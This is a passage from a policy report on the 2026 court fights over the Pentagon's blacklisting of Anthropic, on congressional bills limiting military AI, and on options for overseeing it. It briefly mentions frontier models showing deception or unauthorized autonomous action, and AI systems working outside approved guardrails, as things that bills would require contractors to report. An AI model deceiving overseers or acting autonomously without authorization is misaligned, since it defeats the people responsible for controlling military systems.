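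The Pentagon also skipped required steps. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must conclude that less drastic measures would not work and explain to Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not discuss any. The rules also called for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while still negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

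On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties and, if so, whether the government would have imposed them anyway. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had written in his memo that its growing hostility in the press raised the risk. Yet the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. Lin concluded that the government was making an example of Anthropic for criticizing it.

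She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a risk and taking away its right to compete for contracts. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". With notice, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's belief that it might disable Claude during an operation.

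Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found no final action by five of the agencies that had begun dropping Claude. But she granted a permanent injunction and refused the government's request to delay it for a week.

Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave the Pentagon's uncertainty too little weight. Fortune (2026) reports that government lawyers called the models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon has trouble evaluating them. If so, trust in the supplier matters more than it would if the Pentagon were buying trucks, and a defense secretary can reasonably act on doubts he can't prove.

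Lin's finding of retaliation is open to a stronger objection. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term, so it looks like a penalty for refusing rather than for speaking. Lin pointed out that the dispute had already been widely reported, and that the government later said it feared tampering regardless of what the contract allowed. These points are a good answer to the government's later justification, but they don't fully explain the ultimatum. Her critics could also say that any supplier might now turn a contract dispute into a free-speech case by publicizing it. That risk is limited because her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from such a supplier for ordinary business reasons.

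### The appeals court's ruling in Washington

Katsas, who wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. In his view this is "manipulating" how the product works. Section 4713 uses the word twice, once for what someone might do to a product and once for the effect on its use, and he found that it does not always imply bad intent in either place, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as writing that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called the manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk.

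Katsas then asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. He relied on the refused CDC prompts and the dispute over the overseas operation as evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. FASCSA is the 2018 law that contains section 4713.

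The Pentagon also had to show that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Katsas accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each use of Claude. Anthropic objected that the designation branded it a threat, but Katsas thought an ordinary termination for the same reasons would have been equally damaging. He also noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

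Henderson thought the majority had misread the list. When a general phrase ends a list of specific ones, judges often interpret it as covering only similar things. Because "otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she read it as covering only hostile or deceptive manipulation. She did not believe Congress had in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. At the argument in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", as Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported.

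Katsas has a decent textual argument. Congress already had the older definition when it wrote the 2018 one, but it used "any person" instead of "adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Courts usually assume that such changes are deliberate. Henderson's side can reply that "any person" specifies only who may cause the harm, not whether they must intend it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

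A larger problem is that this definition seems to cover almost any supplier. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, since it could "deny" the government access. A developer that sends out updates could likewise be "manipulating" its product. All the leading AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making nerve agents, so the Pentagon's current AI suppliers would fit the definition too. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary, but if judges defer to that finding, he largely decides which supplier counts as a risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, calls the precedent troubling for contractors.

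The reasoning also fits Anthropic's two red lines poorly, because they were contract terms that the company had no technical means to enforce. The majority worried that Anthropic might build those limits into a later model, but the Pentagon would have tested that model before installing it.

### A conflict the wording doesn't explain

Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, so the different definitions can explain why one designation fell and the other survived, but not the constitutional rulings. Both judges considered that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the company had publicly called for limits on military AI. Katsas took this as a sign that the Pentagon cared about the contract and not the speech, since it had never punished Anthropic during the company's years of advocacy. Lin thought it showed that officials would have quietly made a deal once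 they had punished the company in public.

The two courts may have differed partly because they were judging different acts. Lin considered the section 3252 designation together with Trump's order and Hegseth's post, both of which are full of insults. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower exclusion made through a formal procedure.

The judges also disagreed about urgency. The majority held that Anthropic's chance to object after the exclusion was enough, because the Pentagon needed to act fast and section 4713 allows delayed notice for urgent national security reasons. But the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and was using it in a war. Anthropic had pointed out that the government was requiring it to keep supplying Claude to the military while forbidding contractors to use the model. The government could say it needed time to replace Claude safely, but that makes it harder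 to see why the Pentagon couldn't have given Anthropic a few days to reply first.

### Who supported Anthropic in court

Outside groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs, which let people who are not parties to a case offer arguments. In the Washington case, the D.C. Circuit lists fifteen briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, by Thayer. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology. In California, the libertarian Cato Institute co-signed EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

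Many of these people probably disagree about who should set limits on military AI. Rozenshtein, who wants Congress to do it, also filed in support of Anthropic. A person can think the government should have the final say on military AI and still object when it punishes a company for declining a contract.

In a brief that Lin quoted, the trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" among their members. Those members sell to the government and have an obvious interest in limiting this power. Lin cited that brief, and one by 38 AI workers, as evidence that the penalties would discourage others from speaking, but the appeals court majority sided with the Pentagon.

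### Where the cases stand

On November 18 the government opposed Anthropic's October 13 request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit. Morse predicts that the court will grant the request because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. If it rehears the case, the central question will probably be whether "manipulate" requires a bad motive.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction on April 2, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported on October 12 no further action in the California case since the permanent injunction. About two weeks then remained in the usual 60-day appeal period.

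### What a refusing company now risks

Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can exclude an American company from all Pentagon contract work for building in restrictions the Pentagon dislikes. It doesn't have to show that the company had bad intent, and it can impose the exclusion before hearing objections. The exclusion doesn't extend to the rest of the federal government.

The exclusion may reach further in practice. Contract rules forbid using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", but it is unclear what that covers. National Law Review asks whether it includes a contractor's accounting or personnel software, and expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. Steptoe says the Pentagon has not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly, yet has suggested a ban wider than the statute may allow. A lawful exclusion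 can therefore have some of the same effects as the boycott that Lin struck down.

A company that challenges the government in court also has to win every case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once". Anthropic had to sue quickly in two courts, which a smaller company might not be able to afford.

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent. The company's growth during 2026 is poor evidence that it could have survived those penalties, because Lin's injunction had blocked the broadest ones since March. Anthropic seems able to withstand the narrower exclusion that remains because it sells mostly to businesses and consumers. The same exclusion could eliminate most of the income of a startup whose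 main customer is the Pentagon.

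## Limits set by statute and treaty

A company that wins its lawsuits keeps the right to refuse, but the Pentagon can still take the work to another supplier. Rozenshtein argued in February 2026, a week before the blacklisting, that only legislation can create limits that outlast a change of supplier or president. A contract term stops applying when the Pentagon changes suppliers, and a president can withdraw a predecessor's memorandum, as Trump did in June. A statute would cover any model the Pentagon uses, including one it built itself, and repealing it normally takes both houses of Congress and the president.

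Rozenshtein adds that Congress already sets conditions on weapons, intelligence collection and contractors through procurement law and the annual defense acts. It could specify which AI systems the military may buy, require public reports on how it uses them, and tell companies what they must or must not build in. If Congress agreed with Hegseth, it could use the same power to forbid vendors from restricting any lawful military use.

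Statutes don't always last longer than other rules. Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute, has survived three changes of president, although Trump has now ordered an update. Laws that are hard to repeal are also hard to correct, as with the surveillance statutes written before modern AI.

### Objections to relying on Congress

Congress has been slow to limit AI. MeriTalk quotes Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, as saying that it "is behind," and the bill she introduced in March was still not law more than eight months later. AI companies release new models far faster than that, but a law that governs uses doesn't have to keep up with the models. For example, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would apply equally to every new model.

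Legislators also know less about these systems than the companies do. The 2026 bills mostly deal with this by leaving technical judgments to the Pentagon, which gives part of the decision back to the body Congress wants to limit. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill takes a better approach because it would use the companies' knowledge without giving them a veto. Frontier AI contractors would have to tell the Pentagon within seven days about newly discovered behavior such as deception or unauthorized autonomous action, and the Pentagon would have to tell Congress.

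Congress may authorize what Anthropic refused, and this objection should worry the company's supporters most. Several of the bills provide a legal route to fully autonomous weapons, and González, a critic, told Responsible Statecraft that it is misleading to suggest the proposed legislation would "prohibit" military use of AI. Rozenshtein would probably accept such authorization, because he thinks reasonable people disagree about these weapons and Congress is supposed to decide. A company could still decline the work, but it could no longer say it was filling a gap in the law.

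### Six Senate bills

Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* consists almost entirely of three bans. Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* has longer bans and more procedure. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) focuses on the responsibility of commanders. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (RAIDA Act), from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, focuses on reviews and testing. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* and, with the Republican Tom Cotton, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (WARP Act).

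| Bill | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance in the US | Main exceptions | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails (Slotkin) | No lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment and supervision | No tracking or profiling without an individual legal basis | One-year renewable waiver, for weapons only | Defense secretary, who notifies Congress of waivers |
| HALO (Schiff) | An accountable commander for every engagement; two reviews | No location tracking without a court order; no buying of personal data | Cyber tools, unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons | Senior Pentagon officials; secretary attests to Congress |
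| RAIDA (Coons, Reed) | No lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment; reviews valid for three years | No tracking or profiling without a warrant | Activities that follow "applicable provisions of law"; weapons judged safer than supervised ones | Undersecretary for research and engineering; test director |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI (Gillibrand) | Banned, apart from listed types | No dossiers, risk scores or movement analysis of US persons | Specific threats to the military; weapons that Congress approves | Secretary certifies; Congress votes on the rest |
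| Ultimate Human Responsibility (Kelly) | Certification before troops get unsupervised weapons | Nothing | Some duties apply only "when appropriate given system design" | Director of operational test and evaluation |
| WARP (Kelly, Cotton) | Nothing | Nothing | None needed | Secretary reports to Congress |

The WARP Act would require a study of whether troops who rely on AI lose skills they would need without it, but it contains no prohibitions. Such a loss would matter for any rule that depends on human judgment, because a person who can no longer identify targets unaided is poorly placed to check software that identifies them. The Pentagon could start the study as late as August 2027, and the first report would be due a year after the bill became law.

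### Whether the bills would stop domestic surveillance

Slotkin's bill would forbid the analyst in the earlier example from profiling several thousand US residents from purchased and public records unless the Pentagon had "an individualized, articulable legal basis" for each person. This would apply whatever the origin of the data, so a lawful purchase would no longer be enough. This ban has no waiver. It is also broader than Anthropic's red line, because it applies even to surveillance that isn't "mass" and protects foreigners living in the United States. But the bill does not define a legal basis, so Pentagon lawyers might argue that an internal authorization counts.

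Gillibrand's bill is more exact. It forbids the Pentagon to use AI to make specific products about US persons in the country, such as a dossier, a map of someone's routines or a threat score. The exceptions cover consent, cyber defense and "specific, credible, and articulable" threats to the military's people or property. An officer might stretch the threat exception to cover protesters outside a base, but would have to say what the threat was.

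The HALO Act forbids using AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of tracking the location of anyone in the United States without an individual court order or similar authority. The word "outcome" addresses Tillipman's complaint about OpenAI's contract, which bans only intentional surveillance. But a later section exempts whole categories of systems from the act's bans, including unarmed platforms and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Directive 3000.09 has similar exclusions, which make sense there because it governs weapons. In a surveillance ban, they would exempt a camera drone and perhaps an AI agent that compiles files by itself. Schiff is unlikely to have wanted this, and a judge might therefore read the exemption narrowly, but the Pentagon's lawyers would interpret it before any court did.

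Coons and Reed begin with the strictest rule, a warrant based on probable cause, but then exempt "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If the law lets the Pentagon buy and analyze the records, an analyst can probably do so without a warrant, much as under OpenAI's contract of February 2026. The exemption is odd because the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) presents the bill as following the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that prohibited mass surveillance.

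These bills would bind the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, but generally not the FBI or the immigration agencies. The HALO Act would also apply its bans to any federal agency that receives an AI system or its results from the Pentagon. None of the three bills with the most specific bans gives people under surveillance a right to sue, so enforcement would depend on officials and congressional committees noticing a breach.

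### Whether the bills would stop fully autonomous weapons

Only Gillibrand's bill bans autonomous weapons by default. The Pentagon could develop, buy or use only listed types, mainly supervised defenses against incoming attacks and weapons that apply non-lethal force to equipment. Any other autonomous weapon would need a joint resolution of Congress naming the system and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years. The bill limits Senate debate on such a resolution to ten hours, so a minority could not filibuster it. The bill would have covered Anthropic's red line and gone well beyond it, because it applies to every autonomous weapon, not only those using a frontier model. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other lawmakers had joined the bill and that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defense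 act.

Slotkin's bill and the RAIDA Act both reuse the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin says her bill ensures that humans authorize when and how autonomous lethal weapons fire. But a commander who sends a weapon to attack whatever warships it finds has arguably authorized when and how it fires. The RAIDA Act's two "levels", which appear to define the phrase, only sort weapons by how much danger a malfunction would cause, without setting how much a person has to do at either level.

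Slotkin would also let the defense secretary waive the ban on a weapon for a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require it, and that the weapon departs from the commander's intent no more often than trained operators do under equivalent conditions. This is a sensible comparison, but proving it can take many trials. If operators err at a rate *p*, a weapon that passes *n* trials without an error shows with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse only if (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05. That takes about 150 trials if operators make 2 mistakes in 100, and about 3,000 if they make 1 in 1,000. The bill doesn't set the level of confidence the secretary must have.

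The RAIDA Act has a different exception. The secretary could exempt an unmonitored weapon from the reviews if he found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, told the defense committees, and heard no objection from any of them for 30 days. A committee's objection may not be enforceable, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overrule an executive decision without passing a law, which one committee can't do. A secretary might still respect an objection, since the same committees control his budget. Gillibrand's joint resolution avoids the problem because it is a law.

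The HALO Act would permit autonomous weapons but regulate them in detail. The highest-ranking officer with authority over a weapon would answer for every engagement, however much of the work AI had done. If a drone lost contact with its operators, it could not attack targets that nobody had already selected. Under the bill's definition, a "specific target group" could be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. In the earlier example of a swarm whose targets scatter, the drones could not turn to other tanks of the same type, though it is unclear whether they could chase the original ones one by one.

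Kelly's bill would require the director of operational test and evaluation to certify that any weapon able to choose and attack targets unsupervised allows "ultimate human responsibility" before troops receive it. That means people can understand the weapon, and can supervise or stop it "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a missile designed without a radio link. The director would also have fewer people to do this work, since Hegseth has already cut the office's staff. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

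In the House, two Democrats and a Republican introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, so oversight alone would be enough. For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI. This might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated military database was a non-AI source and checking Maven's suggestion against it would have confirmed the mistake.

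### The defense act for fiscal 2027

These bills are more likely to become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy act that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. Liang found that its AI provisions largely follow Coons and Reed's bill, with substantial parts of Kelly's and the WARP study added. The Republican majority accepted them into the base text, which means both parties agreed, Slotkin told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

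The Senate version forbids the same three uses as Slotkin's bill, and Just Security considers its ban on autonomous weapons stronger because the secretary could not waive it. This is probably less of a gain than it sounds, because a secretary who decides what "appropriate" human judgment means seldom needs a waiver. The Senate version also requires commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility", orders tests in realistic conditions and creates a database of failures.

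Liang judges the committee's text less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, because it follows Coons and Reed. If it keeps their exception for lawful activities, it would not settle the dispute over Anthropic's other red line. It also leaves out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. In the same text, the committee tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, and Liang reads the text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons.

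The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would write the new rules. It orders an update of Directive 3000.09 to cover human responsibility, testing and audits, and extends the directive to AI that recommends or influences the use of force. That would bring in software that only recommends targets, which the directive does not now cover.

As of late November, negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a final act, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The AI provisions don't seem to be the main obstacle. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists the overall budget as the hardest dispute, followed by how to respond to possible new military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according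 to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the current Congress doesn't pass the act before it ends on January 3, 2027, the next one will have to start again.

### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses in November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee and Adam Smith its House counterpart. Their party's win improves the chances of some statute, but Reed co-wrote the bill that contains the broad surveillance exception, so his committee may well start from that text rather than Gillibrand's. The House bill could also be a useful starting point because it has a Republican sponsor.

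Trump would still have to sign, and his June memorandum suggests he would be reluctant. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. By Greenberg Traurig's count in mid-November, Democrats and their allies had at least 255 and 55, so they would need up to 35 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. A separate bill on military AI would struggle to get those votes. A limit inside the NDAA has a much better chance because members of both parties want the rest of the act. Trump vetoed the defense act in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him within days.

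Congress can also attach conditions to military funding, such as forbidding the Pentagon to spend anything on AI profiles of Americans. Such a condition usually expires with the spending bill, so it would be less durable than the statute Rozenshtein wants. The president could veto the bill, but that would hold up the military's own funding.

### Europe and China

The European Union's broad AI law, the AI Act, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes under Article 2(3). Its drafters reasoned that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law suits warfare better. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so a system built for an army comes under the Act if the police later use it. The Act therefore leaves both red lines to national governments when the user is a military or intelligence service. However,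 the EU's defense fund may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over strikes on people, apart from some defensive systems.

Chinese companies have much less room to refuse government demands. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and companies have no independent court where they can challenge a punishment, as Anthropic did. They may still bargain quietly or delay. But publicly refusing certain uses, as Amodei did, would be extremely risky, so in practice the state sets whatever limits exist.

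American company policies don't constrain the Chinese military either. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for intelligence work, although its license prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorized.

### The United Nations talks

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

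A treaty would bind the state itself. A government can avoid a company's policy by changing suppliers, but its treaty obligations would stay the same. When Google and Meta loosened their policies, they argued that restraint only helps rival countries. A treaty would weaken that argument because each government would give up the weapons only if the others did too.

A treaty limits only the countries that join and comply with it. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so one government can weaken or block the text. Countries could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that one. Members can also leave. In 2025, five of Russia's neighbors, including Poland and Finland, decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack. Compliance would be harder to check for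 autonomous weapons than for landmines, since a software update might be enough to let a drone attack without human approval.

The United States could join a binding treaty only if two-thirds of its senators consented, the same 67 votes the Senate needs to override a veto. A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only one of Anthropic's red lines. American law would still determine what the Pentagon may do with Americans' data.

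## Who could check that limits are kept

Even if Congress passed Gillibrand's bans, hardly anyone outside the Pentagon could see what an analyst typed into a model on a classified network. According to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, the Pentagon discloses so little about its AI that neither the public nor legislators can scrutinize it properly.

A useful checker would need access to classified systems, independence from both the Pentagon and the vendor, technical skill, some power to stop a use of the AI, and a duty to report to someone who can act. The table roughly rates the main American candidates.

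| Candidate | Access | Independence | Technical skill | Power to stop a use | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office | Good, before troops get a weapon | Partial | High for weapons | Can delay full production | To the secretary and Congress |
| Pentagon inspector general | Good, unless the secretary blocks an inquiry | Partial | Limited | None | To Congress |
| Congressional committees | What they ask for and get | High, but partisan | Limited | Strong but slow | None |
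| Surveillance court | What the government files | High | Limited | Strong, within its remit | Congress gets its major rulings |
| Cleared company staff | Their own projects | None from the company | High | None | Depends on the contract |
| Incident reporting | What users notice | Depends on who runs it | Varies | Usually none | Depends on the design |

### Testing before deployment

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. A major weapon normally can't enter full production until the office has reported to Congress. The office documented the F-35's defects for years, and the Pentagon did not approve full production until March 2024, partly because the last tests ran late. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 of the jets under low-rate production.

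The main government tester of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Executive Order 14409 has since added a classified assessment of frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep only the tests secret.

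Testing is a suitable way to check the red line on autonomous weapons, since Amodei's objection to them was about reliability. It can do little to check the red line on surveillance, because a model that compiles files on Americans quickly and accurately would pass the tests.

### Inspectors and committees

Inspectors general can examine how people use a system after deployment. The Pentagon's inspector general has a legal right to the department's records, and in December 2025 the office reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending strike details over the messaging app Signal. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement instead. The defense secretary can also block an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. Inspectors general can only recommend action, not order it.

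Congressional committees can cut off money, but they tend to learn late what agencies are doing. The CIA began its secret detention program in 2002, and President Obama ended it in 2009. The Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its investigation in December 2014. By then its staff had worked through about six million pages, and the CIA had apologized for searching computers the staff were using.

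The committees may soon scrutinize the Pentagon more closely. Field (2026) describes a year of public disagreement between lawmakers and the Pentagon in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, and Legal 500 reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon's contracts.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, wants to involve Congress earlier, by requiring the executive branch to get its approval before putting advanced AI into the functions most open to abuse. The advantage is that Congress would decide while it is still easy to say no. The risk is that Congress could approve a broad purpose once, and the Pentagon could then add uses that nobody had described.

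### A court that meets in secret

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after a Senate inquiry exposed decades of spying on Americans. The Chief Justice assigns 11 federal judges to it for up to seven years each, and the government needs their approval for much of its intelligence surveillance inside the United States. From 1979 through 2012 the judges turned down only 11 of about 34,000 applications, but the presiding judge told senators in 2013 that about a quarter of applications in one three-month period had changed substantively under the court's review.

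The court's main weakness is that it knows only what the government tells it. In 2006 it let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on condition that analysts search them only using numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. In early 2009 the Justice Department admitted that an automated alert system had been checking new records against about 17,800 numbers, only about 1,900 of which met that standard. This had gone on for nearly three years, and the NSA said no single person there fully understood how the system worked. Something similar could easily happen with AI.

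A court for military AI would therefore need its own technical staff and the right to read logs. It would probably be better at overseeing surveillance than weapons. Judges are used to deciding whether an agency has a legal basis for searching someone's records, but the D.C. Circuit's deference in Anthropic's case suggests they would be reluctant to second-guess commanders.

### Reports from the people who see the work

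Company engineers with security clearances are among the few people outside the government who might notice a misuse. Federal law protects many employees of defense contractors from retaliation if they report lawbreaking or gross mismanagement to Congress or an inspector general. That protection might not cover reporting a use that broke the company's limits but no law.

A 1998 law also lets intelligence staff and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after consulting the Justice Department. Congress learned of the complaint from the inspector general, whom Trump fired the following April.

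Aviation handles honest mistakes better. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding, but the airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system to spread such warnings. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?* a pilot says they used it because NASA has no enforcement power and protected their identity, and because filing promptly brought limited immunity for an inadvertent violation.

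In May 2026 a House subcommittee drafted something similar for the Pentagon, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Troops, civilian staff and contractors could report AI incidents and weaknesses in good faith. For the most serious problems, the Pentagon would have to confirm that its fixes were in place before it kept using the system. Congress would get an annual report, unclassified except for an optional annex.

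The draft differs from the aviation system in two important ways. It has no equivalent of NASA, because the defense secretary would choose the official in charge, and it forbids retaliation only "on the basis of that report alone". The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) points out that this wording gives contractors less security than they may hope for. A department that wants to drop a supplier can usually find another reason. Wiley also thinks companies might hesitate to share unfinished models if every weakness could end up in a report.

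Even a well-run program would have trouble interpreting its reports. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026) reports that the US military had 39 serious aviation mishaps in 2025, and that the Air Force's rate per 100,000 flight hours has been falling. Nobody has an equivalent of flight hours for AI, so ten reports about a model could mean that it fails often or just that many people use it. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) say that it is hard to work out from the outside why a model failed. Users also have to notice the failure, and an article in Just Security warns that operators may defer to AI even when other evidence contradicts it.

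Reporting of this kind is designed to catch accidents. Under the House draft, an incident is something the AI system does, such as causing unintended harm or working outside "approved" guardrails. An officer's deliberate order to profile thousands of Americans would not count if the Pentagon had approved the project. The program would better suit a case like the Minab school strike, although someone in the Pentagon would first have to accept that AI had contributed to it.

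### Divided control of nuclear weapons

The United States has before now split control of a weapon between two parts of its government. A 1946 law gave custody of atomic bombs to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. President Truman refused to hand the bombs to the military in 1948, but in 1951, during the Korean War, he released nine of them to the Air Force. By 1967 the armed forces had custody of every finished weapon, largely because commanders argued that they might not get the weapons in time.

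The Energy Department and the Pentagon still divide the technical work. Energy Department laboratories design the warheads and help maintain them, while the Pentagon sets requirements and operates the missiles and aircraft. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces give written opinions on whether the warheads are safe and reliable. The Pentagon cannot edit a laboratory's warning, because both departments must pass these opinions unchanged to the president, who forwards them to Congress.

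A government can be slow to act on a safety warning. In 1974 a vice president at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, warned that older weapons carried on aircraft lacked modern safety devices. The Air Force kept one troubling weapon, a short-range missile, on its alert bombers until 1990, when the laboratories' directors raised the matter with Congress.

AI is different because its experts work for companies that sell it, and troops use it every day. But the practice of giving unedited technical opinions seems easy to copy.

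### What a new body could be

A Supreme Court ruling has made it harder to design a new American watchdog. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court held 6 to 3 that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the old protection now covers only an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". Ordering the Pentagon to stop using a system is almost certainly executive power, unless a court does it while deciding a case. So Congress can probably let a board give such orders or protect its members from being fired without cause, but not both.

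The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member federal watchdog for counterterrorism programs, can only investigate and advise. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had no proper legal basis, and Congress ended the program the next year. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* presents the board as a possible model for overseeing AI but notes that the board was small. At the end of 2023 the board had 25 staff, one of them identified as a technologist, and had published eight reports on counterterrorism programs in its history. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

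Recent proposals for new panels mostly give them influence without much power:

- Rutter, in Small Wars Journal, wants a standing panel of company technologists, commanders, and a third group of legislators, lawyers, civil-liberties advocates and allies. It would set binding standards for human control of lethal force and for domestic surveillance, and would require audits before any AI system goes into combat. He doesn't say who would appoint the members or what would happen if the Pentagon ignored them.
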